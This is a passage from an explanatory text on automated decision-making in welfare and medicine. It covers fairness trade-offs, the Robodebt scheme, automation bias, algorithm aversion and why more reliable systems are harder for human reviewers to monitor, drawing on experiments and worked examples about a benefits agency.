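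But the law often leaves the choice open. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that the AI Act mentions fairness only five times and never defines it in its binding text. The paper distinguishes individual fairness, under which people with the same attributes get similar predictions, from group fairness, under which demographic groups receive proportionally similar outcomes. An agency that wanted to flag the same share of two groups with different patterns of claims might need a different threshold for each, so two claimants with identical scores could be treated differently.

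Group measures also conflict with one another, and the reason is arithmetical. Let *p* be the share of a group's claims that are wrongful, *c* the share of wrongful claims the system catches, and *f* the share of legitimate claims it flags by mistake. The odds that a flag is correct are then

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *c* / *f*.

If *c* and *f* are the same for two groups, flags are less reliable in the group with the lower *p*, as with the two groups in which 8% and 2% of claims were wrongful. To make flags equally reliable while still catching 90% of wrongful claims, the agency would have to cut mistaken flags in the second group from 5% of legitimate claims to about 1.2%. Honest claimants in the first group would then be flagged over four times as often as those in the second. Better engineering reduces the number of people affected, but the conflict disappears only if the groups have the same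 base rate or the system never flags a legitimate claim.

A dispute over what counts as equal treatment became public in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true, so rechecking the calculations could not settle which kind of equality the courts should want. Each group's recorded rate of wrongdoing may also mislead, since an agency that investigates one group more closely will find more wrongdoing in it.

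Someone with public authority should make such choices openly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and that the government consider establishing a body to audit automated decisions. Publication would have exposed averaging quickly, though it doesn't force a government to act on criticism. Terry Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms since then protect individual rights better than they address the structural causes of such schemes. Carney had sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals and had ruled against averaging five times in 2017.

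### What a reviewer can correct

Reviewers can correct factual errors in one person's case. When Amato called the department, an officer noticed that her payments had started two weeks later than the calculation assumed and cut the alleged debt by about $420, but left the averaging in place because it was policy. Reviewers can also consider circumstances that a fixed rule ignores, if the rule gives them discretion. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who learns that a failing student has an undiagnosed disability and offers extra time.

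The American health programme gave its reviewers more freedom. Doctors could decide whether to enrol patients whose scores were high but below the automatic cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, much less than changing the target would have. Patients with still lower scores were not referred to the doctors.

Discretion also has a drawback when the rule itself is at fault. A caseworker who quietly refuses to apply it helps only the claimants in their own caseload, while colleagues go on applying it to everyone else. Even tribunal members, whose decisions bound the department in individual cases, had this problem. The Commission found that when they set aside debts based on averaging, the department corrected those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings. A reviewer who suspects that a rule is wrong therefore needs a way to reach someone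 who can suspend it.

### Improving accuracy, safety and alignment together

One argument for working on all three at once is that success in one area can hide failure in another. In the Robodebt case, the Ombudsman's report spoke favourably about accuracy, and ministers and officials cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

The second claim is that progress in one area can make failure in another worse. In its first months, Robodebt's online system deleted some declared income, counted some earnings twice and sometimes crashed. Repairing those faults would have spared some people, but a smoother system would also have raised unlawful debts more efficiently. Likewise, a more precise forecast of medical costs would have reproduced unequal spending more closely. This doesn't always happen. Correcting Amato's dates reduced her debt and did no harm.

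Pursuing alignment alone is also risky. An agency could adopt a lawful rule and then apply it to records that confuse two people with the same name. But requiring better evidence slows decisions, which matters to a claimant waiting for money.

Safety measures help in a different way, by limiting the damage from faults nobody has found yet. Robodebt's last limited release involved about 1,000 people, and the department then moved to 20,000 letters a week without properly evaluating its pilots. If it had compared those first cases with payslips before expanding, the rule would still have been unlawful but would have harmed far fewer people.

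An organisation has to examine all three before launch and after each major change, because otherwise it cannot know which has the worst problems. It can then reasonably put one first rather than spend equally on each. If a live system is cutting off people's income by mistake, the agency should stop the cuts before debating definitions of fairness. For a new system, the agency should normally check first that the rule is lawful and the target is the right one, because these questions are easy to ask early and accuracy cannot make up for a wrong answer. Repairs afterwards are slow. According to the University of Sydney article, Australia assigned 150 public servants to sort out income apportionment, and the department finalised only 83 cases in one five-month period.

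For the benefits agency, this means having a lawyer and experienced caseworkers check whether the system's definition of a "wrongful" claim matches the law before anyone tunes the threshold. If it does, the agency can sensibly spend most of its remaining budget on reducing the 4,900 mistaken flags. Otherwise, the agency does not yet know how many flags are mistaken.

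## Automation bias: why reviewers accept wrong outputs

If the lawyer confirms that the agency's definition of a wrongful claim matches the law, the 4,900 mistaken flags are ordinary errors that caseworkers are supposed to catch. Caseworkers have the file, a telephone and the power to override the software. They would probably get many of these claims right without it, but seeing its recommendation first makes that harder.

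Two kinds of mistake can follow. In a *commission error*, the reviewer follows a wrong output, as when a caseworker stops an entitled claimant's payment because the system flagged the claim. In an *omission error*, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not point it out, as when agency staff approve one of the 200 wrongful claims that the system fails to flag. A caseworker who carefully checks every flag can avoid commission errors and still make omission errors, because nothing on the screen gives them a reason to look closely at the 93,300 unflagged files.

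### How a recommendation changes the check

Suppose the system flags a claimant because income records show two employers at once. She has changed jobs, and her old employer was late in closing its payroll record. Without the system, the caseworker would open her file with no particular answer in mind, but now "stop payment" appears at the top of the screen. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on an initial suggestion *anchoring*. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people anchored more strongly on AI advice when they had less time to decide.

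The recommendation also narrows the search for evidence. The caseworker looks for something that would explain the flag, finds the second employer and stops looking. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this search using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants had to click on a gauge or graph to see its reading, so the researchers could tell what each person had checked before accepting a diagnosis. The results suggest that people make commission errors in three ways. Some do not check all the readings they need, some see a reading that contradicts the aid and discount it, and others open the right reading but fail to take it in, which the researchers compare to looking without seeing.

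Incomplete checking seems to be the most common reason reviewers accept wrong outputs. In earlier experiments by the same group, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not verified it properly. Requiring caseworkers to open the payroll record would reduce incomplete checking, but it wouldn't help if a caseworker opened the record and didn't take in the end date.

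Checking also starts to look like a lot of work. Accepting the flag takes one click, whereas overriding it may take a telephone call, a wait for documents and a written explanation. The caseworker has to spend that time before knowing whether the check will change anything. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) write that people defer more readily to outputs that are harder to verify.

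Finally, an automated recommendation can make reviewers feel less responsible for the decision. The psychologist Linda Skitka gave two explanations for this in Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, and they may treat the computer as another member of the team. They also tend to defer to authority, and a computer can seem like an authority. A caseworker might assume that somebody has tested the system thoroughly and that the decision is no longer entirely theirs.

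The evidence for this last step is mixed. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes hiring research in which reminding people that the final decision was their responsibility made no difference. If a weakened sense of responsibility were the main cause, the reminder should have helped.

### The founding experiment

Most later work cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* The participants were 80 undergraduates who took part for course credit, as Skitka makes clear in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Some later accounts call them flight crews, possibly because press coverage described the experiment alongside separate trials with professional pilots.

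Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They also pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction for six others.

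| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 with no prompt | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students who had no aid and watched the gauges themselves. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

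The students followed the aid's mistakes even though they underrated its accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. Excessive faith in the aid therefore does not fully explain their errors. Students who said the aid had let them offload responsibility tended to make more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they were asked about this after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than what caused it.

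The aid still did more good than harm, since students who had it responded correctly to about five more events per hundred. The abstract of the 1999 paper mentions only that people without the aid did better at monitoring, which may be why many summaries leave out the overall gain.

In a second experiment by Skitka, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, even though both members of each pair knew they were responsible for monitoring. Having two caseworkers approve each stopped payment may therefore not double the scrutiny.

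Professional pilots also showed automation bias. In separate trials that Aviation Today describes, pilots on a simulated flight received a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, then said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

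### Wrong advice from AI

Most recent experiments are medical, partly because researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis. The best known is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

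| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The higher figures are for radiologists who saw correct suggestions, which may have improved their accuracy and so widened each gap. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

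Omission errors also occur with AI. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. This is stronger evidence of harm than the mammogram ratings because it includes a comparison with unaided reading, but it comes from only ten readers.

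*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both kinds of error in 120 medical students, who prescribed drugs on a simulated system that gave correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. In the simplest scenarios, correct support reduced missed prescribing errors by 38.3% compared with no support, and incorrect support increased them by 33.3%. The students accepted 65.8% of false alerts, almost the same rate at which Skitka's students had followed wrong instructions two decades earlier.

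Liu and colleagues summarise a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that found a similar pattern. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy to well below what the professionals achieved without AI. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because a success rate above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

Trials with language models are newer and smaller. Qazi and colleagues (2026), whose trial Sánchez also reviews, recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Half could consult ordinary suggestions from a language model on six written cases. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately. Training did not fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison,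 so it cannot show whether training reduced the effect.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases where they could see it, compared with 38.8% where they could not.

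About two-thirds of the errors that doctors appeared to copy from the software would probably have happened anyway, because doctors and the software often get the same cases wrong. The remaining difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant, and the doctors' overall accuracy improved when they used the software. One author works for Medsys AI, which makes the software, though the team published its data and code.

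Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, also used a model's real errors. They asked 28 physicians to diagnose five cases of rare blood disease, first alone, then with a language model's ten suggestions and finally with its reasoning as well. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the model's list, physicians often failed to improve on their first answer, and some replaced a better answer with a worse one. Those replacements are the real harm, since it is hardly surprising that physicians didn't improve when the advice contained nothing useful.

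### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

Expertise reduces automation bias only to a degree. In the study of blood diseases, less experienced physicians gained from the model's advice and specialists did not gain significantly, which suggests that the people who benefit most from good advice are also the most exposed to bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) attributes much of the reported automation bias to the choice of participants. Five of the studies that found it used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others with experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence, and four more with experts found none. That explanation does not fit the radiologists, who were doing a familiar task and still followed most of the wrong suggestions.

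Beck and colleagues ran the largest test of effort and attitudes, with 2,784 participants. Each person checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against ten tables from company reports. Every figure was described as correct "according to the AI", although the researchers had written the suggestions. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to mark it as wrong.

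Participants who had to enter the correct figure when they rejected an AI suggestion rejected fewer suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as evidence that people correct AI less when correcting takes effort. But these participants also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The extra work seems to have discouraged careless rejections as well as justified ones. An agency that makes its caseworkers write a paragraph for every override can expect fewer overrides, but it cannot tell from that number alone whether decisions have improved.

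The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Caseworkers may similarly notice a mistyped income but accept a misapplied entitlement rule, even when they try hard.

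About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions, and the sceptics were more accurate overall. However, four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, so a habit of rejecting suggestions was likely to improve a participant's score. The sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions. With a system that was right 95% of the time, this could easily make them less accurate than more trusting colleagues, so the result is not a good reason for agencies to hire sceptics.

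Language models may add to the difficulty because they can present a wrong answer in fluent, confident prose. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a coherent recommendation discourages people from working out an alternative, making uncritical acceptance more likely. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. To test it, researchers would have to give reviewers the same wrong conclusion in both polished and plain wording.

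Automation bias may depend less on advice coming from a machine than the name implies. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally. An agency that replaces its software's recommendations with a senior colleague's may therefore not make its reviewers any less likely to accept wrong advice.

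### Rejecting good advice, or following it selectively

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting an automated recommendation in favour of their own judgement even when the recommendation is more likely to be right. People become more averse after they see an algorithm make a mistake, and research cited by Beck and colleagues found this even where the algorithm outperformed humans overall. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people working with an aid that recommended manoeuvres followed it on 75.3% of trials where it was right and 56.6% of those where it was wrong, so they noticed some of its errors but also rejected about a quarter of its good advice.

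*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both tendencies in a military setting. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

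The cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed, and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjustment for differences between the groups. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, though the experiment cannot establish this. The public sample dates from 2022 and the cadets' from 2025, when people knew much more about AI. Both groups gave an answer before they saw any advice, which may be one reason they followed it less often than the radiologists did.

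Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets and the public rejected good advice at almost the same rate (44.4% and 45.1%), and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. These rates are probably too high. The researchers say they analysed trials in which AI advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people each did five easy trials, and about four in nine trials included AI advice. That would produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice of any kind, yet the analysis includes 1,592. It therefore seems to count people who already agreed with correct advice as having rejected it. The same problem would make both groups look less likely to follow wrong advice than they were.

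Aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. At the agency, a caseworker who distrusts the software might keep paying a claim the software correctly flagged, and the claimant could later face a much larger debt.

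People can also follow the same advice for one group and question it for another, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call *selective adherence*. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three experiments they ran in the Netherlands to test for it. In the first, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert.

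The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many families, often from ethnic minorities, of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but with one positive result and one negative, selective adherence is less well established than automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* examines the same question in hiring.

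Selective adherence would be hard for the benefits agency to spot. Suppose the system wrongly flags 5% of legitimate claims in two ethnic groups, and caseworkers override 60% of the mistaken flags in one group but 30% in the other. Then 2% of legitimate claimants in the first group lose their payments, and 3.5% in the second. An audit of the software would find equal error rates for both groups, and the overall override rate would look like evidence that caseworkers were using their own judgment.

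### What planted errors cannot show

Most of these experiments show that people are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often reviewers follow it at work. Sánchez notes that 30% of the test suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong, a much higher share than with systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

It is hard to say whether experiments with volunteers overstate or understate automation bias at work. Reviewers at work have more at stake than volunteers, and often have more time, a patient's history or a colleague to ask. On the other hand, frequent errors in an experiment can put volunteers on their guard. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure by the aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of good performance did. Reviewers who seldom see a failure may become less vigilant over months, which an hour-long experiment cannot measure.

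The agency's caseworkers would face both frequent and rare errors. Of the claims the system flags, 73% are legitimate. That is an even higher error rate than in the mammogram study, and a caseworker who checked a few dozen flags would learn to doubt them. Among unflagged claims, only about one in 470 is wrongful. An experiment in which the system is wrong in a third of all cases doesn't match either error rate.

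Planted errors also differ from real ones because researchers choose where to put them, and may choose cases that most reviewers would otherwise get right. Real errors tend to fall on difficult cases, which is why the Spanish doctors so often made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its suggestions. Unless a study includes people who work without the advice, researchers cannot tell which errors the advice caused and which would have happened anyway.

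Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. That acceptance rate is well below the rates in laboratory studies.

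If the agency's caseworkers accepted a quarter of the 4,900 mistaken flags, 1,225 entitled people a year would lose their payments. At the 65% rate from Skitka's experiment, the number would be 3,185. The agency could estimate how often its own caseworkers accept mistaken flags by hiding the recommendation from some of them for a random sample of flagged claims, then comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it.

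## Why a more reliable system is harder for people to monitor

Suppose the supplier delivers the much better version of the benefits system, which wrongly flags 490 people a year instead of 4,900. About one in 5,000 of the claims it leaves unflagged would be wrongful, compared with one in 470 before. Claimants would be better off, but people are worse at catching rare errors, and caseworkers would get little practice at dealing with them.

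### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers faced this problem in chemical plants and cockpits long before modern AI. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who distrust human operators automate every task they can and leave the rest to the operators. The operators then have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, but someone who has spent months watching a screen may overshoot and then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own handling. People usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have had the least practice. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half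 an hour before a shift to get a feel for this, but there is no time to do that in an emergency.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the human watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If an organisation installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how a human monitor could tell which of the computer's decisions to accept.

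Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The paper bases its argument on other people's studies and deals mostly with processes that can run out of control in minutes. A benefits claim can usually wait a day, and Bainbridge accepts that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Caseworkers don't need fast reflexes, but they still need to know the rules and have practice applying them.

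Bainbridge also describes monitoring as "very boring but very responsible" work, and knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar frustrations among psychologists and computer scientists, who had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

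### Five errors a day or one a month

Consider a reviewer who checks 100 cases a day, 220 days a year. The table compares two systems, assuming that errors occur independently.

| | One error in 20 cases | One error in 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the reviewer meets | 5 a day | 1 every 20 working days |
| Chance of a day with no errors | 0.6% | 95% |
| Errors in a year | 1,100 | 11 |

A reviewer who finds no errors in a day of checking the first system has almost certainly missed at least one. Finding none is normal with the second system, so the reviewer comes to expect that the next case will be fine too, and is right 1,999 times out of 2,000.

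A more reliable system also provides less feedback on how well its reviewer is working. If the first reviewer becomes careless and catches only half the errors, corrections fall from about 25 a week to 12 or 13, and a supervisor could notice within a fortnight. If the second reviewer also starts catching only half, corrections fall from 11 a year to five or six, which could easily be chance. The reviewer may never learn of the missed errors unless someone complains or an auditor reopens the files.

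Eleven errors a year also give a caseworker very little practice at spotting them, especially if the errors are of several kinds. A new caseworker could go a whole year without seeing the system misread a hospital stay, and so not learn what that mistake looks like.

### Complacency when the system is steady

The classic experiment on complacency is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The researchers measured how well participants spotted the malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes,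 participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the alternating one.

This result is more about steadiness than high reliability, because some people in the constant group had a consistently poor routine. So it does not prove on its own that people watch a better system less. But a system that makes one error in 2,000 will look steady to the person checking it.

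Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, regardless of how the routine behaved. Complacency therefore seems to depend on other work competing for attention. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey reached the same conclusion. It added that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not remove it. A caseworker who approves recommendations between telephone calls is working in the conditions that produce complacency.

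### Missing what seldom appears

People can also overlook rare things when looking for them is their only task. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking out for hazards.

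Detection gets worse still when targets are as rare as a very reliable system's errors. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the searchers were playing a game in which they looked for 78 kinds of banned item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs note that one sign of breast cancer, distorted tissue structure, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms.

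Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. In some experiments, they caught many of their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on a test of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If this is right, a chance to correct the last answer would help less than hoped, because someone whose mind was elsewhere may not realise they made a mistake.

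Trying harder doesn't seem to help much. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher who studied breast screening estimates that the rarity of cancer may explain about half of the cases radiologists miss, and argues that people have little voluntary control over the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven changes to the task, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also led to more false alarms.

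These laboratories usually treat a target as rare if it appears in 10% of cases or fewer. The reviewer who sees one error in 20 cases is therefore already searching for something rare, and a more reliable system makes errors even easier to miss. But the evidence comes from people searching pictures, and the effect may be smaller when a caseworker has to read a payroll record line by line.

### Taking over after a failure

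Sometimes a failure is obvious, such as when the benefits system goes down for a week and caseworkers have to decide claims without it. How well they cope may depend on how much of the work the system had been doing. Human-factors researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* as a trade-off in which more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the system works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

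Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree of automation is higher when a system does more of the task, for example by recommending an action as well as analysing the information. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated the rankings with performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better routine performance (0.51) but worse performance when people had to resume the task by hand after a breakdown (−0.34).

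The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments that compared systems that analyse information with systems that choose what to do. For the agency, that would be the difference between software that lists discrepancies in a claimant's income records and software that recommends stopping the payment. The correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, but the −0.90 seems to rest on only two experiments, because the other four did not measure recovery.

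Experiments differ on how much automation it takes before people become worse at overseeing a system. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people recovered less well from automation failures when they no longer carried out the task themselves. But they were more aware of the situation when the system chose between options for them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that choosing keeps people alert.

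Most participants in these experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, instead tested licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator, with software that helped them follow operating procedures. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and their awareness of the situation rose.

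Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve in the plant failed in this study while the software kept working. Good software would be expected to help people deal with a broken valve. They also objected that the awareness measure tested crews on which readings were important, not on what those readings currently were, and that each condition had only eight crews. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of touch. The first objection is the strongest, and it means that the nuclear study leaves the lumberjack effect largely untested. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has yet settled whether the effect applies to professionals doing complex work.

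### Losing skill, and relying more over time

Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They counted only procedures done without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

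If using AI caused the fall, a few months of use made experienced doctors noticeably worse at working without it. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it. The patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the researchers did not measure, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. The study also cannot distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a temporary habit of waiting for a prompt. The result is a good reason to run a randomized trial, but it is weak evidence that AI erodes skill in general.

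Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, set out what such a trial should measure. Suppose that caseworkers who have never had the system decide 80% of claims correctly. On the first day they use it, the figure is 88%. After six months of use it is 83%, and if the agency then takes the system away, it is 76%. Assume also that caseworkers who never get the system stay at 80% throughout. The four effects that Wang and Baiocchi define would then be:

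| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | +8 points |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | −5 points |
| Global | Long use against no use | +3 points |
| Skilling | Removal after long use against no use | −4 points |

The global effect is always the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. A one-day pilot would therefore lead the agency to expect eight points when it would actually get three. The Polish researchers were looking for something like the skilling effect, but they had no group of doctors who worked without AI over the same months.

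To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some people to use the system throughout, others never to use it, and the rest to start or stop on staggered dates. In many trials, each person instead sees the advice in some cases and not others, chosen at random. Habits formed in the assisted cases can then carry over into the unassisted ones and distort the comparison. Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

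They offer a method, not new measurements of people, and do not assume that reliance always gets worse. Some users learn when to trust a system, while others tire of its alerts and start ignoring them. Early errors can also cause lasting algorithm aversion, so people could underuse a system that improves after a bad first month.

### When weaker monitoring is an acceptable price

A more reliable system can cause less harm even if people check it less carefully. If the reviewer in the earlier example catches 80% of errors when one case in 20 is wrong, 220 errors get through each year. If the supplier reduces errors to one case in 2,000 and the reviewer then catches none, only 11 get through. Those errors would have to be more than 20 times as harmful, on average, as the earlier ones for people to be worse off.

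Careful checking also takes time that staff could spend on something else. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a test of AI reviewers checking financial statements, a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error leads to a loss of ten hours, so checking everything saves time only if more than 4.5% of the statements are wrong. If one statement in 20 has an error, reviewers spend nine hours to prevent a ten-hour loss, but at one in 2,000 they would spend 900 hours to prevent the same loss.

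A lighter check can still be worthwhile at error rates where a full one is not. In the same test, an AI reviewer caught 32% of the faulty statements when it looked up one line and 100% when it looked up all nine. At those prices, a single look-up is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds about 1.6%. Human reviewers may detect errors at different rates, but they face the same kind of trade-off, so a caseworker who checks less after errors become rarer is not necessarily complacent.

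This argument holds when errors are independent, do similar amounts of harm and can be corrected later. It fails if the rare errors are severe, since 900 hours of checking at the same price would be well worth the money if it prevented a death. The argument is also weaker if improvements remove the obvious errors first, leaving those that are hardest to spot and slowest to repair.

Errors can also come in clusters. At one error in 2,000, the agency's 100,000 claims would produce 50 errors a year, and all of them could follow a single faulty update. A caseworker who saw ten in one afternoon might well raise the alarm, but if 50 caseworkers each saw one after months without any, each could dismiss it as a fluke. Poor monitoring would also make it harder for the agency to notice if the error rate changed.

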